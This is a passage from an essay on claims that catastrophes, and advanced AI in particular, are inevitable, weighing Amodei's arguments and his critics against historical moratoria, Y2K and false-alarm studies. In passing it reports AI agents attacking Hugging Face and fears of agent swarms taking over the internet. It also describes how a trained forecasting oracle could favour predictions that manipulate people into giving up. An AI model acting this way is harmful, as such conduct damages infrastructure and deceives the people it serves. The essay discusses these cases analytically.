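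A middle position seems more useful. Its core idea, roughly as the philosopher Jacob Ross puts it, is that at every moment you should do the best you can, holding fixed only what is not up to you then. Holly Smith, who devised the original Procrastinate case, showed why this limit matters. A driver in a tunnel is stuck behind a slow truck. She is about to change lanes, which is illegal there, and she will not accelerate. Given that she will change lanes, she should accelerate, to hold up the traffic less. Given that she won't accelerate, she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she drives into the back of the truck. The mistake is to treat as settled two things that she is deciding at that moment.

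Dummett reaches a similar point by considering how we know the future. He says we do so in two ways, by predicting it from causal laws and by intending to bring it about. A council that "knows" it will not lower the reservoir this afternoon knows this mainly because it doesn't intend to. It cannot use this forecast as a reason not to lower the reservoir, since the forecast would be false as soon as the council changed its mind.

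Later decisions are different because the council does not control its successors' votes and has to estimate them. Suppose it can either rebuild the dam, which would take ten years of steady funding, or dig a modest overflow channel this summer. A finished rebuild would be worth 100 to the town and the channel 60, but a rebuild that a later council abandoned halfway would be worth nothing. Failure will seldom be certain, and *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), a post on a philosophy blog, raises the case in which it is only overwhelmingly likely. In the dam example, the rebuild is the better choice only if the chance of finishing it is above 60%. A council that puts the chance at 20% should dig the channel, unless it can raise the chance above 60%, for instance by setting the money aside now where its successors cannot easily spend it on something else.

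The council is not entitled to count its own reluctance to approve this year's funding as one of the obstacles. The same is true of a whole society, although almost everyone in it can truthfully say that the decision belongs mostly to other people. When voters treat the government's inaction as fixed and ministers treat the voters' indifference the same way, a failure that they could prevent together begins to look unavoidable.

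The middle position does not satisfy everyone, because it still allows a person's bad character to reduce their duties. Baker describes a woman in the control room of a power plant who could save everyone by holding down a lever, but there is a spider on it, and she knows that she would let go and run. If she sounds the alarm instead, half her co-workers will live. Sounding it may be the best thing she would actually do, but she can hardly tell the families of the dead that she was justified. Baker concludes that our ordinary ideas about duty and free will contradict each other, and he may be right. But everyone in the dispute assumes that the professor can write his review and that the woman can hold the lever. They disagree about how to respond to a predictable failure, and none of them infers that the failure was unavoidable.

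### When nothing can prevent it

Sometimes prevention is impossible. Chrysippus allowed that some events are fixed whatever one does, and his example was the day of Socrates's death. The Lazy Argument's conclusion that nothing could save Socrates would then be true, but it would not follow that nothing he did that day mattered. By Plato's account, he spent the day talking with his friends, and before drinking the poison he bathed to spare the women the work of washing his corpse.

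Preparing for a disaster becomes more worthwhile as the disaster becomes more likely. Suppose shelters would cost 100 and cut the loss from 1,000 to 700. If the risk of disaster is 10%, they avert an expected loss of 30, which is less than they cost. If the disaster is certain, they avert 300. A claim that disaster is inevitable is therefore a reason to move money from prevention to preparation, such as stocks of food and medicine, evacuation plans, and copies of records that survivors will need.

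If a catastrophe would leave no survivors, most preparation is useless, but delaying it would still help. Putting off the deaths of eight billion people by even one year would give them up to eight billion more years of life in total.

Officials also have reasons to tell people the truth. Someone who learns that she has a year left may want to spend it differently, and officials who hide this make that choice for her. Some patients do prefer not to hear a prognosis, and nobody can ask a whole population in advance whether it wants to know. But officials may also be mistaken about what is unavoidable, and keeping the evidence secret shuts out the people most likely to find the error.

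The reasons for looking after people hardly depend on how likely a catastrophe is. Parents who expected one would still have a duty to feed their children. A hospice nurse does not expect to cure her patients, but she still relieves their pain, keeps her promises to them and sits with them when they are frightened.

### What would justify the claim

Carneades said that even Apollo could foretell only events whose natural causes made them necessary. It had always been true that Marcellus would die at sea, but no earlier causes made his death necessary, so even a god could not have foretold it. Likewise, a person who claims that a catastrophe is inevitable should be able to identify existing causes that are sufficient to produce it, whatever anyone now decides.

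Dummett's paper suggests a way to test claims that a catastrophe is inevitable. He argues that nobody can consistently believe all three of these things: that an action makes an event more likely, that the action is in their power, and that they can know whether the event will happen independently of whether they intend to act. An astronomer can predict an eclipse without considering what anyone intends, but someone who says that war is inevitable usually can't predict war that way. If he would lower his probability of war on learning that both governments had agreed to withdraw their troops, he has made a conditional forecast and combined it with doubt that the governments will act to avoid war.

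Someone who claims that no action would lower the risk of a catastrophe still has to show that he has considered the right measures, including those that people could take but are unwilling to. A long record of councils ignoring engineers is good evidence that the next council will ignore them too, but it doesn't show that lowering the water behind a dam would fail. He also needs a reason why no remedy could work in the time left, because people may simply not have thought of one yet. Suppose astronomers have measured an asteroid's orbit precisely enough to know that it will hit the Earth in three weeks, and no rocket that could deflect it can be ready in less than a year. Then the impact is unavoidable, and the orbit and the rocket schedule are the evidence. Twenty years earlier, astronomers with equally good measurements could have been just as sure that the asteroid was on course to hit,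 but there might have been plenty of time to push it aside.

Evidence of this sort will rarely be complete, but even a small doubt that a disaster is inevitable can be worth acting on. Suppose someone is 99% sure that nothing can stop a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000, but allows a 1% chance that a certain measure would cut the risk by 50 percentage points. The measure then averts an expected loss of 5, so they should pay for it if it costs 4.

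## The claim that a dangerous technology cannot be stopped

A dangerous technology, unlike an asteroid, arrives only if people build it, so anyone who calls its arrival inevitable is predicting what companies, governments and scientists will do. Like a forecast of heavy rain above a dam, the claim concerns only the cause of a possible catastrophe. But it rules out the most obvious precaution, not building the technology.

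### The case for the claim

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a fuller version of "someone will build it anyway" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He believes that terrorists could use AI to kill millions, but he calls the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable".

Part of Amodei's reason is that he considers the formula for powerful AI so simple that such systems almost emerge by themselves from enough data and computing power, and nobody can make the world's engineers forget it. If one company gave up, he writes, others would build the same thing "nearly as fast". They would have a strong incentive, since he estimates that trillions of dollars a year are at stake, on top of the military value. Even if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, by agreement or by law, he expects that authoritarian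 countries would carry on, and he does not see how anyone could convince them to stop without a way to enforce a deal.

The lack of enforcement makes the other difficulties worse. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the photograph doesn't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A government that is willing to stop if its rivals do might still carry on because it cannot check whether they have stopped.

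The reaction to Amodei's later proposal for a slowdown seemed to bear him out. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI. Alberto guessed that a slowdown "ain't happening". The US and Chinese governments did set up a hotline for AI incidents soon afterwards, but it doesn't commit either of them to slowing down.

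The weakest part of the case is the assumption that many actors can build the technology. The newsletter writer mtslive, in *America First*, claims that only one country can produce a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and asks whether the United States could slow AI progress alone. Anthropic itself calls computing power the most important ingredient of such models and says that democracies have a substantial lead in it. Advanced chips can't be copied like a formula, and few factories can make them. Amodei relies on this in the same essay when he says he wants to deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies to slow them down "for a few years". He also says that export controls "appear to mostly just work". If so, outsiders can slow AI in at least one country that doesn't want to slow down.

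Regulation can also change the financial rewards of a technology. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that new technologies bend "toward money" but points out that regulations determine which uses make money. A product attracts less investment if a company may not sell it or must pay damages for it.

### One developer and all developers

Suppose there is a 95% chance that somebody will build a dangerous AI system within fifteen years. If one leading developer stopped, its rivals would hire its staff and take over its customers, so the chance would fall only to 90%. An agreement among all capable developers, with enough inspection to catch most cheaters, would lower it to 20%.

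Suppose also that such a system, once built, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000. If one developer abstains, the risk of catastrophe falls from 9.5% to 9%, which averts an expected loss of 5. The agreement cuts the risk to 2% and averts an expected loss of 75. If either course itself means a loss of 50, only the agreement averts more than that.

On these figures, a developer is right to say that stopping its own work would not stop the technology. But developers could stop it if they all stopped, just as a war would end if every soldier went home.

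The developers may fail to agree, but even an attempt with a one-in-fifteen chance of success lowers the chance of arrival by 5 percentage points on average, the same as one developer's abstention. An attempt with a one-in-four chance lowers it by almost 19 points. Anyone who dismisses the attempt as hopeless must think its chance of success is very low, but the claim that "others will build it" includes no estimate of that chance.

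One developer's choice can also change the chance of an agreement. If that chance is 10% when the developer carries on, the overall chance of arrival is 87.5%. If its abstention shows good faith and raises the chance of an agreement to 20%, the overall chance falls to 76%, a drop of 11.5 points and more than twice the direct effect. But a company that stops developing the technology might lose its influence over laws and its rivals' practices. If its departure removed any chance of an agreement, the chance of arrival would be 90%, higher than the 87.5% if it had stayed.

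Anthropic's strategy depends on that last possibility. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company leads the market and its rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to build superintelligence also induces its rivals to race. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has measured which is larger.

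Some people who take the "others will do it" argument seriously have designed measures that would apply to everyone at once. Anthropic has proposed a pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries joined it under verification. Fudan University summarises the reasoning: a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world safer. At MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current applications in use. Verification is central to their plan because they assume that the parties don't trust each other, whereas Amodei in January treated distrust as a reason to give up on the idea. It is uncertain whether their methods would catch a determined cheat.

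### Amodei's two claims about inevitability

Amodei opens his January essay by calling humanity's passage through powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable". Soon afterwards he calls the belief that doom is inevitable "false and self-fulfilling". The two claims are compatible because the first is about the cause and the second is about the harm. Amodei thinks people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and he calls the odds good.

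But if nobody can stop the builders, everything depends on making AI safe in the time available. Anyone who accepted both this and MIRI's warning would have to conclude that doom is inevitable unless better methods arrive first. Amodei avoids that conclusion because he thinks the pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument" for proof. He may be right, but if he is wrong, he has already ruled out stopping the builders, which is the other way to survive.

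Amodei's complaint about self-fulfilling beliefs also applies to his own claim that the technology cannot be stopped. A developer that is sure its rivals will build powerful AI has a reason to build it first, and rivals that see this have a reason to do the same. Amodei offers evidence for his claim, but the pessimists offer evidence for their view too.

It's also unclear exactly what Amodei considers inevitable. He writes that the creation of powerful AI was "probably inevitable" from the invention of the transistor, or arguably from the time people learned to control fire. People controlled fire for hundreds of thousands of years without building a computer, so powerful AI could be inevitable in this sense and still arrive at almost any date. This gives no reason to think that governments couldn't delay it by ten years. To argue that they couldn't, Amodei has to rely on his points about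 rivals and money.

Amodei's plan was for democracies to use chip controls to gain a lead, then spend some of that lead on building AI more carefully. Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had in effect reaffirmed his commitment to racing. Mowshowitz thinks AI is on a path likely to kill everyone, and the head of the company with a reputation for responsibility was offering "a slight moderation".

Mowshowitz also noticed that Amodei said nothing about building the capacity to slow down later. This omission matters even if a halt is impossible today, because Amodei himself sees "a decent chance" that much stronger action will eventually be warranted, and preparations such as a register of chips would keep that option open. Mowshowitz quotes another critic, Harlan Stewart, who said that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should act as though the situation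 might be very dangerous unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. In 2026 Amodei wanted stronger evidence of danger before he would support stronger measures.

### What changed in September 2026

Eight months later, Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. Second, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

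Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei did not propose halting model training, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he still insisted that China must not overtake the United States and its allies.

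Neither of his two reasons makes a slowdown easier to achieve. The formula was as simple in September as it had been in January, the profits were as tempting, and China had not offered to wait. But he had changed his mind about how urgent the danger was and how much good the extra time would do. In 2023, he writes, a pause made little sense because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

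This is a good reason to want a slowdown more in 2026 than in 2023. But in January he had said a substantial slowdown was untenable, which is a different objection from saying it would be a waste of time. His change of mind suggests that "untenable" had partly meant "not worthwhile". In his defence, the embedded evaluators address one obstacle he had named, because they could check whether companies were keeping their promises. But they would work inside companies that agreed to admit them, and the rival he worries about most is an authoritarian state.

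In November Dario Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The 14-day wait would delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

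Lifland also disputes that a pause is infeasible. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to convince China that the offer is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. The pause would give up some of the lead, but it would test the assumption that rivals will not wait, which Amodei treats as known.

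### Technologies that people have held back

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, made the best-known argument against the inevitability claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that many people who feared AI had dismissed the idea of slowing it down without examining it. She argued that people have often held back technologies that would have been valuable to somebody, such as nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. She also doubted that the competition over AI is really an arms race. The winner of an arms race is better off than the loser, but a country gains nothing by building AI first if the AI is likely to kill everyone, including its builders. A rival that understands the danger would therefore want to stop too, unless it thinks it can build AI safely.

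In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily paused some genetic engineering experiments because they feared the risks. Early in the decade, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer the most worrying experiments of this kind. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with safety rules that required stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The United States government issued its own guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the early fears faded. By 1982 patients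 could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

The biologists paused their experiments even though they had rivals and knew the claim that the technology could not be stopped. But the pause lasted only months, and they then went back to work. Only a modest number of laboratories could do the experiments, most depended on public grants that a government could withdraw, and few companies yet had money at stake. A moratorium on AI would have to restrain some of the world's richest companies for much longer. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers can coordinate a short delay and use it to write rules, but it is weak evidence that a more ambitious moratorium would work.

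Biological weapons are a harder test, because a rival did cheat. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. An international convention banning the weapons followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975, but it included no system of inspection. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed tainted meat, and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

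People who expect authoritarian governments to break an AI agreement can fairly cite this. Yet most countries never built biological weapons, the United States did not restart its programme, and no state is known to have used them on a large scale since the Second World War. Restraint was imperfect, but it was much better than a race in which every major power stockpiled anthrax.

The United States also lost fairly little by giving up germ weapons, because they are unreliable in battle and it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Amodei fears that a country that fell behind in AI could end up subjugated. Germ weapons also have no civilian customers, whereas the AI models that worry people also write software and answer letters. But AI should be easier to police in one respect, because training the most powerful models takes huge data centres that draw as much electricity as a city, and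 these are harder to hide than a weapons plant that can pass for a vaccine factory.

How tempting a technology is depends partly on the rules, though there is some truth in the sceptical view that people give up only the technologies they don't badly want. A country that genetically modified its children might hope for large advantages, yet hardly anyone has tried. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, a Chinese court sent him to prison.

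### Denying inevitability without naming an alternative

ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, Meta's AI chief, criticized this assumption in a November 2026 post. He called it a "particular form of lazy thinking" to suppose that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. People who accept that assumption never ask whether to build superintelligence, or how fast.

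According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, the Berkeley statistician who complained that Wang named no alternative, wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately while the government negotiates with China to extend the halt to other countries. He thought Wang had avoided this option because it would take power away from the industry's leaders.

Wang wrote again the next day, insisting that "this path is not inevitable" and this time giving examples. Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and signed the industry's safety accord, and Mark Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote "the vast majority" of their computing power to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. This last proposal is a real alternative and could slow the race if everyone followed it. But Wang mentioned no way to check that they did, and "the vast majority"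 is too vague for an inspector to enforce. The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* also notes that he did not say whether Meta's own approach belongs to the "default path" he wants the industry to leave.

### A finding or an excuse

The economist Albert Hirschman called this kind of argument the "futility thesis" in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), a study of how opponents of reform have argued since the French Revolution. People who make this argument claim that a reform will have no noticeable effect because deeper forces decide the outcome. Hirschman also described the perversity thesis, that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want, and the jeopardy thesis, that it will endanger something valuable that people already have. He thought such arguments could be right, but that people made them too readily and declared a reform futile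 before anyone had had time to learn from its first failures.

Hirschman noticed that it is hard to argue that a reform would be both futile and perverse, because a futile reform barely affects society and a perverse one provokes a violent reaction. Amodei's claim that halting AI is "infeasible and undesirable" has a similar difficulty. He thinks a halt is undesirable partly because authoritarian states would build AI first, which could happen only if democracies were able to stop. So he seems to mean that stopping everyone is infeasible and that stopping only some is dangerous. Both may be true. The danger is a good argument against stopping alone, but the case against a verified agreement still depends on the claim that stopping everyone is infeasible, and the main evidence for that is what he expects China to do.

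The claim that nobody can stop a technology is a finding if the people making it have examined what everyone could do together and can explain why that would fail. They should also be able to say what evidence would change their minds, such as a rival's offer to admit inspectors. The claim looks like an excuse if they have considered only what they could do alone and use that conclusion to oppose rules for everyone.

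Amodei's financial interest is a reason to be suspicious of his argument. Quartz wrote that his January essay read partly as "a positioning statement", and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But a financial motive does not make his argument about China wrong.

A company's response to a proposed rule that would also bind its competitors is more revealing. If it builds dangerous AI only because others would do so, it should welcome the rule and help to write it. By this test Amodei does fairly well on slowing down, since he has proposed legislation to limit the whole industry, and less well on stopping. Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who found "inevitability and helplessness" among people who build AI and said that some want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on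 their own. They are right about how little one developer can do, and that is a reason to ask for the outside force.

Repeating that a technology is unstoppable can help bring it about, because each developer hurries when it expects the others to. The forecast would then come true, but the technology would not have been inevitable, because the developers would have stopped if they could have trusted one another. Over time, though, repetition can also make the technology harder to stop. Governments that consider controls hopeless don't train inspectors or keep track of chips. As chips spread to more countries and companies borrow against expected profits, governments that could have arranged a halt this year may be unable to in five years.

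## Forecasts that change what they forecast

The claim that nobody can stop AI is one of many forecasts that can change the outcome they predict. If an engineer tells the council that a dam will fail, the council may drain the reservoir and prevent the failure. An asteroid's orbit, by contrast, stays the same whatever astronomers announce.

The sociologist Robert Merton made the problem famous in 1948 with the story of a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank cannot pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. The rumour was false when it started and became true because people believed it. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Amodei thinks belief in inevitable doom works the same way. A self-defeating forecast becomes false because people react to it, as when a radio station warns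 of a traffic jam and enough drivers choose another road to prevent it.

Whether a forecast defeats or fulfils itself depends on how people respond to one another. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. A flood warning reaches both, so if the mayor predicts that hardly anyone will come to fill sandbags, some residents (the hermits) will come because the town needs them, and others (the trackers) will stay at home because they don't want to be the only ones there.

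In the biblical Book of Jonah, God sends the prophet to tell the people of Nineveh that their city will fall in forty days. Jonah runs away because, as he later explains, he expects God to show mercy. When he finally delivers the message, he mentions no condition under which the city would be spared. The king orders everyone to fast and put on sackcloth anyway, because God might relent. God does relent, and Jonah is furious. His prediction did not come true, but it saved the city. Taken literally, it was a claim of inevitability, which gave the Ninevites no reason to fast, but the king treated it as a conditional warning.

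### Announcements that stay correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a public forecast of a preventable disaster can be right, although Jonah's experience suggests otherwise. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year about opinion polls that influence elections.

Write q for the risk that a forecaster announces, and R(q) for the risk that remains once people have heard the announcement and reacted. The announcement is correct if R(q) = q. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. Suppose that R is continuous, which means that a slightly different announcement never makes the true risk jump. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true risk cannot be lower than that, and if she announces 100%, it cannot be higher. So as q rises from 0% to 100%, the true risk starts at or above the announced one and ends at or below it. Because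 neither of them jumps, they must be equal somewhere along the way. (Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to several quantities at once.)

Suppose the town below the dam responds according to R(q) = 0.8 − 0.6q. The last column of the table also assumes that people give up and do nothing if they hear a figure above 90%.

| Announced risk | Risk after people react | Risk if people give up above 90% |
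|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 32% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 32% | 32% |
| 90% | 26% | 26% |
| 100% | 20% | 80% |

If nobody reacts, the risk is 80%. But if the engineer announces 80%, people take precautions and the risk falls to 32%. If she corrects her announcement to 32%, they relax and the risk rises to 61%. Announcing 61% would bring it to about 44%, and further corrections would bring her closer to 50%, the only figure that is still right after people have heard it.

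Announcing 80% would leave the town with 18 percentage points less risk than the correct announcement of 50%, so an engineer who cares more about the town than about her record has a motive to exaggerate. If nobody ever gave up, announcing 100% would reduce the risk most. But if people give up when the announced risk is above 90%, announcing 100% brings the risk back to 80%, the same as if she had said nothing.

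Giving up can also create a second correct forecast. If people gave up whenever the announced risk was above 70%, announcing 80% would produce a risk of 80%. The engineer could then announce either 50% or 80% and be right, but the town would be much worse off with 80%. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* applies the same mathematics to an AI "oracle" whose predictions can influence the events it predicts. If forecasts are penalised by their squared error, a common scoring method, the average penalty would be 0.16 for announcing 80% and 0.25 for announcing 50%, so training an oracle to minimise the penalty would favour the announcement that makes people give up.

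Sometimes no announcement is correct. Suppose that the council lowers the reservoir whenever the engineer announces an overall risk above 50%, and otherwise leaves it alone. On her earlier figures, the dam is 95% likely to fail with the reservoir high and 5% likely to fail with it low. Any announcement above 50% therefore reduces the risk to 5%, while any other leaves it at 95%, so every figure she could announce is wrong. The proof no longer applies because the council's rule makes R jump at 50%. She can avoid the problem by giving both conditional figures, which remain correct whatever the council does.

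Even where a correct announcement exists, it is hard to find. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know R itself, including how far people will believe her. After seeing a poll, some voters move toward the party in the lead (the bandwagon effect) and others toward the party that is behind (the underdog effect). *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, by Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, reports that published studies differ on the strength of both effects. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, also found that in a more general model of markets under uncertainty, a correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 result therefore disproves the claim that public forecasts of human behaviour must always fail, but forecasters can seldom use it to find the number to announce.

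### The night nothing happened

In public debate, the "prevention paradox" usually means that a successful warning looks like a false one. (Epidemiologists first used the phrase to mean that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering very little to each person in it.) The standard example is the year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so a computer could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies spent several years and a lot of money on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

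That quiet night is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. A quiet night was certain if the bug was harmless, but it was also likely, say 90%, if the bug was dangerous and the repairs were good. Someone who had thought the two explanations equally likely should afterwards have given "harmless" a probability of only about 53%. To learn more, one has to find out what happens to unrepaired computers.

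Some organisations tested for Y2K failures in advance by setting their clocks forward. Thomas (2017) reports in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* that when a Swedish nuclear utility did this in 1998, its reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. At a Chrysler assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. These tests are better evidence than the uneventful start of 2000, because they show what the unrepaired systems would have done. They also show that failures would often have been expensive without being catastrophic, since a reactor that shuts itself down has failed safely. Kraft, the food company, tested 832 industrial controllers and found that a tenth used dates and that 4% of those, or about three controllers, had problems. Kraft still counted all its controllers as critical, because it would have had to stop production if it could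 not tell whether food was properly cooked.

Other faults remained after the repairs. More than 150 pregnant women in Britain received wrong Down's syndrome screening results because a laboratory system miscalculated their dates of birth. A botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

Thomas, who had led Y2K services at the consulting firm Deloitte, considers the repairs a major success. The economist John Quiggin also had a reputation at stake, because he had predicted a non-event. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he concludes that most of the hundreds of billions of dollars spent was unproductive or misdirected. He recommended "fix on failure", which means repairing systems only when they break, except for critical ones. His main evidence, which he also gives in *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), is that countries that did almost nothing were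 unaffected.

This is the right kind of comparison, but those countries were not completely unprepared. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* replies that suppliers distributed software patches worldwide, so people who did not prepare benefited from the work of those who did. Newsday adds that many countries relied on computers less than the United States. Thomas says that better tools cut the cost of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies, which let latecomers catch up cheaply. These replies explain how countries that spent little could have escaped a real danger. But some early spenders also checked their microwave ovens, and the replies don't show that this was necessary.

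The dispute is easier to settle if one separates the warnings. Engineers who said that many important systems would mishandle dates were right, as tests proved, but people who predicted the end of technological society were almost certainly wrong. Thomas accepts that some of the exaggeration came from firms with equipment to sell, but thinks some of it was necessary to get attention. It is still unclear whether the whole effort was worth its cost, which Thomas puts at $300 billion to $500 billion on admittedly poor evidence. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin complains that almost nobody seriously researched the alternatives. The Australian Senate approved of its country's A$12 billion in spending in a five-page report. An American report called the repairs a success but agreed with Quiggin that small businesses had been right to wait and fix systems only when they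 failed.

The warnings themselves could also have done damage, because frightened customers can cause a recession even if every computer works. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat from Y2K was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

### How often alarms turn out to be false

To judge an old warning fairly, we need to know what the speaker said would happen if people did not act, and whether they did. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing note on disaster warnings, counts any warning as a false alarm if the event does not follow. That definition works for storms, which forecasts don't affect, but it would make Jonah's warning a false alarm. A fair judgment also depends on the evidence people had at the time. A forecaster who gave a disaster a 10% chance was not wrong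 just because it didn't happen, and only a long series of such forecasts can show whether 10% was too high.

Critics of precaution often claim that governments regulate dangers that don't exist. Hansen and Tickner tested that claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a study of hazards that governments had mostly ignored for too long. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was absent. They relied first on reviews by international scientific bodies, then on national reviews, and then on scientific journals.

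| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody had regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy brought another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

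The other three false alarms concerned the sweetener saccharin, the irradiation of food, and a disease of American maize.

The swine flu case began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and until then a new strain had always led to a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and 40 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of those patients had died. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people than among others, and the government suspended the programme. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere that winter, even in countries that had not vaccinated, which shows that the alarm was false and that the vaccine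 had not prevented an epidemic.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people could have died. But one member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed this. Its leaders feared that distribution would take too long once people were falling ill. They may have been right, but the committee should have discussed the proposal, because it would have kept both options open.

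The review is good evidence that lists of false alarms are unreliable, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false. The sample came from critics' lists, so nobody knows how well it represents warnings in general. If scientists eventually cleared everything in the undecided category, false alarms would rise from 4 to as many as 36, or 41% of the cases. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

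Hansen and Tickner's definitions also lower their count of false alarms. The warning that the MMR vaccine caused autism was false, and British parents who believed it left their children unvaccinated. Yet it is classed as an "unregulated alarm" rather than a false alarm, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. A risk counts as real if there is a hazard and people are exposed to it, whether or not the regulation was worth its cost. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored. That may well be true, but they collected only alleged false alarms, so their study cannot measure the ratio.

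### Enlightened doomsaying

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it was often unjust to mock people whose warnings had not come true, because the warnings may have helped prevent the disaster. "To have been wrong may have been their merit," he wrote of the alarmists. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, he argued that when forecasts about a powerful technology conflict, people should give more weight to the worse one. Humanity can manage without the benefits of a new technology, but it cannot recover from extinction, and he held that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's existence.

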